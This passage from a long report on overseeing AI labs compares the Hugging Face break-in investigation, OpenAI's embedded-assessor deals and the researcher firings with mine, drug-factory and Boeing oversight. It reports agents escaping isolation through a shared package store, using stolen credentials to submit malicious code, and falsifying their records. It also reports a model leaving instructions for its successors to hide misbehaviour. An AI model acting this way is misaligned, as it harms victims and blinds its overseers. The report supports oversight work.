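On 19 December Blix told reporters that the declaration gave "relatively little" evidence on weapons of mass destruction, according to UN News' *Iraqi declaration leaves many questions unanswered, UN experts tell Security Council* (2002). The Guardian's *No New Information in Iraqi Dossier* (2002) quotes him as finding "a good bit of information about non-arms related activities" but not much about the weapons. *U.N. Unable to Confirm or Disprove Iraq's Weapons Declaration* (2002) reports that his commission could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statement that it had no such weapons.

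The length therefore did not prevent a first verdict, and these accounts do not show that Iraq padded the text to slow the inspectors down. But a longer text makes it more work to conclude that a fact is missing, because the reader has to go through all of it instead of stopping once the fact turns up.

Even with 12,000 pages, the inspectors did not have everything. In January 2003 Blix reported that a search of a scientist's home had found about 3,000 pages of documents after Iraq had claimed to have no more papers, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). Searches after the American-led invasion that March found no stockpiles of banned weapons, so Iraq's central claim was probably true, although it had not managed to prove it with the 12,000 pages it sent.

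### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had far more text to read and even less time. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 29 July 2026 they agreed seven questions with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned about it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out, among other things, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

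OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. The investigators received some 1.2 million entries from this improvised message board. The agents had split long files into hundreds or thousands of fragments, which had to be reassembled before anyone could read them. This left roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The store also held almost 19 million other entries, which the investigators checked with an OpenAI researcher and judged not to be deliberate communication.

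OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. AI models process text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and these transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. Even at an assumed one million each, nobody could have read them all in the time available:

1,300 transcripts × 1,000,000 tokens × 0.75 = 975 million words

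975 million words ÷ 250 words a minute = 3.9 million minutes, or 65,000 hours

65,000 hours ÷ 2,000 working hours a year = about 32 person-years

At 250 words a minute, three people reading for eight hours a day would have finished about three transcripts in six days. That speed is generous, because logs full of code take longer to read than ordinary prose.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed further agents. They looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid access to the model through OpenAI's programming interface), which OpenAI provided free. The company's filters against hacking content interfered with the work until OpenAI let the investigators use the model without them. OpenAI also raised their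 usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At that rate, reading 1.3 billion tokens once would take just over three minutes.

Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI used volume as a tactic. Most of the material came from the incident, in which hundreds of agents wrote to each other for days. Some came from the investigators' requests for broader data to find out what the smaller sets had left out. OpenAI had not known what its own records contained either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened.

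### What the AI readers got wrong

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for the three investigators to read. It was often hard to understand and often didn't emphasise the most important findings. The investigators ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. On their last visit, they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of those searches.

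Some errors were plain mistakes by the AI readers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of some of their own records, and the first search for deception missed this.

Other errors were matters of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it answered that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had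 approved the submission.

Spot checks caught some of this, but short passages from transcripts or the message board were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes they found. They also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, a risk that comes with relying on a lab's own model. Yet they judged a similar investigation in the same time "completely infeasible" without AI.

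### The first 285 transcripts

The choice of transcripts caused a separate problem, which better reading could not have solved. On the first visit the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added some 200 when they asked for more. The company had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The investigators did not know how much of the attack this search had missed, though it was a plausible place to start. They received the full message board only late on their final day, and their first draft said they could not draw confident conclusions.

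On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data, but also offered to continue with what they had if they could state the limitation clearly. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest would take substantial extra time, and invited them back for two more days to work on the existing material.

To measure the gap in their transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during that second visit and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to agents in their transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

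After the investigators reported this gap, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back again. It used a simple search for the message board's name to select 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had identified the agent behind six more. Many transcripts had small gaps or broke off early, so the investigators estimated that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

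The larger set changed their understanding as well as their confidence. They could now see who had written and read a message, which let them work out the order of events in the agents' larger projects. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of these projects, was an agent's name.

### What a random sample can find

An overseer who cannot read everything can still learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose that a share p of the items contains a certain problem. Each item drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − p, and all n items in a sample are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one example is therefore

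1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the number of items an overseer would need for a 95 per cent chance.

| Share of items with the problem | Items to read |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold for any collection much larger than the sample, so 299 items are enough whether there are fifty thousand log files or a million. In a small collection the overseer needs somewhat fewer, but finding a rare problem still takes a lot of reading. If only one of 1,300 transcripts contains the problem, the overseer has to sample 1,235 for a 95 per cent chance of including it. A safety authority may care most about such rare events, because a single successful escape can matter more than a hundred failed attempts.

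The length of the items matters too. Reading 299 transcripts of a million tokens each would take about seven and a half person-years, so human readers would do better to sample messages or short stretches. They would then need more context to understand the samples, as the investigators at OpenAI found.

The formula works only if every item has the same chance of selection. A random set of 285 transcripts would have given the investigators a 94 per cent chance of seeing any behaviour present in one transcript in a hundred. Their 285 came from a keyword search, so that figure does not apply. If an overseen organisation picks the sample and deliberately leaves an item out, the overseer will not find it there, however many other items it reads. An honest selector can also leave the item out by using the wrong search terms.

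Sampling fails when the list is incomplete, even if the overseer draws the sample. The authority in the invented lab could have sampled the register of runs every day for a year without finding the small run filed under "debugging".

The investigators at OpenAI dealt with this by checking one record against another. If many messages on the board can't be matched to a transcript, then transcripts are missing. An overseer could similarly compare a lab's list of training runs with its computing bills, or its incident reports with the staff's chat messages. But the board and the transcripts both came from OpenAI, and an agent that left no trace in either would have escaped notice. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had shared files through other services, although they believe this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

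### How far AI reading helps

An AI reader can cover the whole collection, which removes the need to sample, but only if it recognises problems. If it misses half the examples at random, the effect is the same as halving the prevalence. For a problem in 1 per cent of items, the overseer would then need a sample of 598 instead of 299, which is manageable. A reader that consistently excuses a certain kind of behaviour is much worse, because it will do so in every transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol's generous accounts of other agents look more like this second kind of error.

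AI reading seems most dependable where a person can check the answer. When an AI agent traces a message to its author, it cites a particular line in a transcript, which an investigator can read. The investigators also used AI agents to help estimate when each action happened, since the transcripts lacked exact times. They tested the method on about 139,000 actions whose times they already knew. The median error was about 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. They report no comparable test of how well the AI readers judged whether an agent meant to deceive.

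METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found a similar divide in other work. When progress was easy to verify, AI agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They performed significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement or an understanding of an adversary. An overseer needs both abilities to decide whether an odd gap in a lab's files is an accident.

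This evidence supports using AI to find and sort material while people decide what it means. People should check what the AI has discarded. Suppose an AI sorts a million short log entries and flags 2,000 as suspicious. Staff can read the flagged entries, then draw 299 at random from the rest. If they recognise problems reliably and find none, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the discarded entries contain a problem. That could still leave thousands of bad entries, but the overseer would have a measured limit on how many the AI missed. Before the AI starts, the overseer could also mix in entries that people have already judged, then count how many of the bad ones the AI flags.

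A small authority may not be able to afford this. The credits used at OpenAI come to about $300 per transcript, and the company under investigation supplied them. Later models may be cheaper to use and have better judgement than those of mid-2026. But even a perfect reader of the first 285 transcripts would have seen only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack.

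## Control over documents, witnesses and published findings

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts that outside investigators read after the Hugging Face break-in. The managers of an overseen organisation make many choices like this for the overseer, often through a liaison. The liaison can decide what the overseer finds out without refusing a request.

### Four things management can control

Management can control who receives a request, which staff may speak, what the overseer sees on site, and what the overseer may publish. A liaison can do useful work in each of these areas, but the role can also turn into a filter.

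| What management controls | What a liaison usefully does | When the role becomes a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a request | Knows which team holds a file and what that team calls it | Narrows the request without saying so, and nobody else may answer it |
| Which staff may speak | Finds the engineer who did the work and clears them to discuss secrets | Picks every witness, sits in on interviews, or learns who came forward |
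| What the overseer sees on site | Arranges passes and explains unfamiliar systems | Gives staff time to change what the overseer will see |
| What the overseer may publish | Marks trade secrets and details that would help an attacker | Removes evidence because it is embarrassing |

In the invented joint lab, a liaison could have told the safety authority that the escape tests were filed as "containment checks". The same liaison could also have decided, perhaps honestly, that a small run labelled "debugging" was not what the authority had in mind. The authority has a chance of catching that mistake if it can also search the lab's files itself, but will probably never learn of it if every request must go through the liaison. The FBI's lawyers were gatekeepers of this kind when they read each page before the inspector general could.

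### Warnings sent underground at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia owned by Massey Energy. Federal law requires inspectors to examine every underground coal mine at least four times a year and makes it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which employs the inspectors, and an independent panel set up by the state's governor each investigated the disaster. Both reported in 2011 that mine staff had regularly warned crews that an inspector was coming.

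An inspector had to pass a guard at the mine gate, who announced the arrival by radio, and surface staff then told the crews underground. Before the inspector reached the working areas, foremen had time to improve the airflow, spread crushed limestone over the coal dust to make it less explosive, or stop cutting coal. The inspector could then accurately measure conditions that existed only because of the visit.

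At Upper Big Branch, guards' reports of visitors warned staff that inspectors had arrived. Guards have good reason to report visitors, since a mine must know who is underground in an emergency. Federal investigators also found that foremen noted hazards in an internal book on production and maintenance but left many of them out of the official examination book, which inspectors read.

In October 2011 a jury convicted Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, of making false statements to investigators and trying to destroy records. He had told them that company policy forbade guards to give warnings, although he had instructed guards to give them. He received a three-year prison sentence. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included the warnings and received 21 months. Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, went to prison for a year after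 a jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to violate mine safety standards. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges.

The convictions leave little doubt that staff gave the warnings, but it is harder to say how much the warnings contributed to the explosion. Federal investigators concluded that burning methane had set off coal dust that the company had allowed to build up, whereas Massey blamed a sudden inflow of natural gas. The agency's internal review also faulted its own inspectors for failing to identify or act on some of the mine's problems, errors that surprise visits would not have corrected.

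### Drug factories that expect the inspector

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories abroad that make medicines for the American market. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that the FDA generally gave these factories notice of an inspection, sometimes as much as 12 weeks. Most inspections inside the United States were unannounced. Much of the difference is due to practical constraints, since inspectors need visas and the FDA could waste money sending them overseas to a factory that is temporarily closed.

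GAO also reported that the FDA generally did not send translators. Inspectors often relied on an English-speaking factory employee or an interpreter supplied by the factory, which GAO noted could cast doubt on the accuracy of what they heard. A company translator hears every question before the worker does and chooses the words for every answer. An inspector who doesn't speak the language would have no way to notice if a laboratory worker said "we ran the test again until it passed" and a loyal manager, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone, translated this as "we confirmed the result".

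In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, building on a pilot in India and China. It said it had found serious deficiencies in foreign factories more than twice as often as in domestic ones, even though the foreign factories had advance warning. Factories evidently can't hide everything when warned, since they can't replace a contaminated water system or years of bad records in a few weeks. But the comparison doesn't show how much more inspectors would have found without the warning. The FDA did not promise to end advance notice, so the effect of the expansion depends on how many foreign inspections are now unannounced. It also depends on who interprets, because an inspector who arrives unannounced may still need the factory's interpreter.

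Outside assessors at an AI lab need employees to explain unfamiliar code and internal jargon, much as an inspector needs an interpreter. If the assessors and the lab agree in advance on a list of models and dates, the lab also knows where the assessors will look. Advance notice does less harm if the evidence is a log that nobody can alter than if it is a coal tunnel that a crew can tidy up in half an hour. It matters more when assessors want to watch how staff respond to alarms, because people may behave differently when they expect to be watched.

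### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, clause by clause

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, published its own account of the terms and will study "subversion", a model's attempts to get round the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under human control.

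Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, they will have about 500 person-days, nearly thirty times the 18 that the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent on site. Four months would also allow about twelve rounds of requests and follow-up questions, even if OpenAI took five working days to answer each one and Apollo needed two to study the answer. Apollo did not say when the work would start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

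The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because both sides agreed on these claims in advance, OpenAI cannot later say that Apollo tested the wrong thing.

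Apollo may examine only the models and periods that it has agreed with OpenAI. This makes it hard to test the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, because finding nothing in two months of logs is evidence only about those two months. The limit could also hide a link between one version's behaviour and another's. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself, telling them to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. An assessor with access to only one of two versions might find such instructions without seeing whether the later version followed them, or see the concealment without finding the instructions.

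OpenAI will provide relevant code and training data, and let Apollo query intermediate checkpoints. It will also hand over records of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for good results. These records include the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote down. Apollo needs them for the claim about training, because a model may have learned to deceive if deception earned it high scores. A score on the finished model can't settle whether this happened. TecnoAndroid reports that John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that outsiders need training data and evaluation logs to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down.

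**Grounds for withholding.** OpenAI may withhold material if providing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. All three grounds are reasonable, but Apollo will find it hard to check how OpenAI applies them. OpenAI's engineers are best placed to say whether retrieving something is feasible, and a training method can be both a valuable secret and the cause of a dangerous behaviour. The promise about unfavourable material restricts only OpenAI's motive, so OpenAI could withhold a damaging document that also contains a secret without breaking the promise.

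Apollo may talk to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo with confidential information relevant to the research, Apollo must stop the conversation and go through OpenAI. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. That helps if Apollo already knows whom it wants to speak to. It helps less if an employee has noticed something odd and wants to mention it privately, because OpenAI would presumably learn of the contact before the conversation could continue.

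Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in the same NPR report that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had listed protection against blind spots among the benefits of outside assessment. Managers who choose the witnesses can supply people who know about problems the managers already recognise, but they are less likely to think of someone who knows about a problem they have missed.

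Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two days during training. Apollo can check the logs and publish the gap if they confirm it. If the logs are missing or outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

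This rule is sound because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company should have a chance to correct them before publication. But OpenAI loses little by refusing to confirm a remark if readers learn only that it would not confirm something. The attestation rule also makes the limit on periods matter more, because evidence from outside the agreed dates might have let Apollo prove the engineer's remark without OpenAI's help.

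**Redaction.** Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Apollo says OpenAI "may request redactions" of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI has a stronger power and can limit the supporting evidence that becomes public. TecnoAndroid adds that Apollo objected, arguing that researchers should be able to share results with a suitable outside audience even if the developer tries to stop them.

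Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside management and oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will have the full reports and can talk directly to the assessors. Managers therefore cannot hide a finding from the committee by redacting the public version. But the committee is part of the overseen organisation, so outsiders still have to trust it to act on what it reads.

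Apollo may state its methods and limitations, including any questions it could not assess, and explain how redactions affect a reader's ability to judge the findings. It regards this right as essential. Financial auditors similarly report a "scope limitation" when missing evidence prevents a full conclusion. Such a statement cannot recover the evidence, but it should stop OpenAI from presenting an incomplete assessment as a clean one. A specific statement, such as "OpenAI withheld the reward data for one of the three runs we asked about", would be far more informative than "some information was unavailable".

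### What the other three assessors may do

OpenAI's terms differ a good deal between the four organisations. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, access depends on what each evaluation needs and may include checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible.

| Assessor | Task | Room to choose and main limits | Payment from OpenAI |
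|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff | Paid |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run; terms of the second assessment not final | Unpaid, may accept computing or API credits |
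| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance | Unpaid, may accept computing or API credits |
| Goodfire | Studying models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Described only as "deep access"; reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers | Paid |

METR appears to have the most freedom to follow a lead. It can test relevant checkpoints, read records of the model's behaviour during training and testing, and see what OpenAI's monitoring system flagged. It chooses its own searches and experiments and can change them as it learns more. OpenAI wants METR to look for failures that its own tests and monitors may have missed, so a fixed list of questions would not have suited that aim.

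METR has this freedom within only one training run, and cannot examine another even if its findings give it reason to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though the invented lab's most worrying run was a small one.

Unlike the others, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, work that Infobae reports is planned for 2027. The study could show whether findings change decisions, but Transluce would need to learn what managers knew and when. Approved safety documents may record the final decision but not the objections people raised before it.

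Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an overseer's. It studies how models work internally, a field called interpretability, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire says it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a safety authority that needs a judgement on whether training should continue could not rely on it as it could on METR's work.

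According to Von Arx, only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Access to Slack would help assessors most when they are still finding out what exists. For example, a search for complaints about a training run could turn up the "debugging" file that nobody thought to list. Access would also expose private conversations and product plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could reduce that exposure by giving assessors access only to particular teams' channels.

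### The dispute over publication

The November terms followed weeks of argument about who would control the assessors' reports. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October.

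The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. According to one of the sources, the precautions under discussion included having lab employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at a competitor at the same time. The bar would address leaks directly, though it would be hard on a small organisation with few specialists. Observation would give a lab much the same view of an evaluator's work as a factory gets by supplying the interpreter. An observer could answer questions quickly and stop a careless leak, but would also see which files interested the evaluators and who talked to them.

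Anthropic disputed that it had sought significant control in all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

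OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The two companies' replies therefore describe different powers, since a right to approve a report covers everything in it, including the conclusions, while a right to redact applies to particular passages. But a company can still make a conclusion much less persuasive by redacting the evidence for it.

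Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are common among technology companies. They cause more trouble in AI evaluation because, as another source with knowledge of past dealings said, information that labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

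In their report on the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company, but stood by their findings. According to Reuters, they also acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

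Even with a right to publish freely, evaluators who depend on a lab's invitation may soften their wording to protect their chance of another investigation, without being asked to. Payment can add to the pressure. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which removed the financial motive but not the wish to be invited back.

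### Three dismissals at OpenAI

While the companies negotiated these terms, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who made their objections public on 8 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

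Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed that access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

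OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three fired researchers had described in their letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

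Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the Wall Street Journal's sources said the dismissals concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak, Balesni and the sources all connect the case to outside contacts, but they disagree about whether anyone shared something improper. OpenAI did not publicly describe what each person had done and said it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the company enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext.

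According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is his account of what they told him, and he has a stake in the dispute. Still, an engineer who saw a liaison lose his job over contacts with an overseer would have reason to be careful, even if there were good grounds for firing him.

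Critics of OpenAI's list of approved staff tend to overlook its advantage for the employees on it. These employees know that the company has authorised the conversation and that Apollo must follow a set procedure before publishing what they tell it. This should protect them better than an informal understanding that talking to METR is part of the job. Employees not on the list have no such assurance, and after the dismissals they have more reason to keep quiet. They may include people who disagree with their managers about a risk.

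### Critics and the case for a first step

Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what outsiders examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine reported that OpenAI also approves individual members of the research teams in many cases. Its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which the article disclosed. Korbak called the September pledge of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retreat from quietly.

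OpenAI replied to such criticism that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September. OpenAI also seems to have moved first. Reuters noted that Anthropic had named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but had said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Apollo called its own agreement an ambitious first step.

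Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to invite credible outsiders to study important questions, but he also says plainly that it does not meet the September pledge. The programme was not entirely voluntary, since OpenAI was under heavy political pressure after the summer's incidents. OpenAI presented it as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that AI companies signed in September. But the accord did not specify how outside reviews should work, so OpenAI could have met it with something weaker, such as a consulting firm's review of documents.

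Critics who call these assessments a public relations exercise are right about access. OpenAI selects the runs, periods and witnesses, and for some assessors it selects the documents too. An assessor who reasons independently from evidence that the company has chosen can still reach the wrong conclusion, as the Hugging Face investigators could have done if they had stopped at 285 transcripts. The charge is weaker for the conclusions, because Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding and say what it could not examine, and METR decides which failures to look for.

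Equal terms for all four would not necessarily be better. METR needs freedom to search a training run, while Transluce needs to understand how managers reach decisions. A common contract might give both only what the most cautious lawyer would accept. The differences become a problem if the assessors with the widest access have the least freedom to publish. Goodfire may be an example, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI, but the two organisations have disclosed too little about the terms to tell.

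Apollo could settle part of the argument by publishing a few counts that would not reveal trade secrets with its first report. It could state how many employees it suggested and how many of those OpenAI approved, how many requests the company turned down and on which of the three grounds, and how often the company declined to attest to something an employee had said. If OpenAI approved nearly everyone and declined almost nothing, the restrictive clauses would matter less than critics fear.

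## Delegated checking at Boeing under the FAA

OpenAI's embedded assessors come from outside and need the company's permission to speak to its engineers. In American aviation, a manufacturer's own engineers do much of the checking that the law assigns to the government, and they already have passes, passwords and expert knowledge. Their access did not prevent the government from misunderstanding an important part of Boeing's 737 MAX when it approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the new airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

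### How a company employee makes a government finding

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Congress first allowed the government to delegate some of this work in the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to authorise whole companies to do it through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024). Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. The employees who make findings for the FAA under it are called unit members.

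In outline, a new design goes through five steps:

1. The FAA decides which safety rules apply.
2. Boeing submits certification plans, which explain how it will show that each part of the aircraft meets those rules. The FAA retains some of the approvals for its own engineers and delegates the rest to Boeing's unit members.
3. Boeing's designers carry out the analyses and tests.
4. A unit member reviews the results of a delegated item and makes the formal finding that the design complies. An FAA engineer makes the finding on a retained item, sometimes after a unit member has recommended approval.
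5. The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can issue itself or let unit members issue.

A delegated finding may reach the FAA only as a signed form. FAA engineers can audit the underlying work, but they don't have to read it before the finding takes effect.

Boeing pays the unit members, and its managers influence their careers. But when members act for the FAA, they are legally distinct from the company and must work independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority to work independently and keep their other duties from interfering. A member who refuses to sign may delay an aircraft that their employer urgently wants to sell.

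### Why regulators delegate

After the second crash, the FAA set up a team with members from NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), includes a defence of delegation, which most aviation authorities use because it gives them access to expertise they could hardly employ themselves. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers.

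Some of the 1,500 inspected parts or handled administration instead of reviewing engineering. Still, the FAA would have needed an office about 33 times as large to replace them one for one. It would probably have had to recruit many of the replacements from Boeing, and their knowledge would have become outdated once they stopped working on new designs.

Supporters can also point out that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. This makes it hard to argue that delegation is inherently reckless. But Boeing received its ODA only about halfway through those years, and many of the aircraft in service had been approved before then. Better engines, pilot training and air traffic control may explain much of the improvement.

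The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. The FAA was not sufficiently involved with one system on the MAX.

### How MCAS outgrew its description

The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing had used a version of MCAS on a military tanker and at first planned to use it on the MAX only at high speed.

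The Transportation Department's inspector general published a timeline of the certification in 2020. According to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* (2020), the timeline shows that Boeing's choice to present MCAS as a modification of existing controls dated back to 2013. This suited the company's aim of limiting extra pilot training. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that a 482-slide presentation included two lines on MCAS.

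Those two lines may have seemed reasonable to the people who wrote them. The early version of MCAS was fairly mild, and Boeing's engineers did not consider the system new because the tanker already had it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed because the MAX version differed from the tanker's in important ways.

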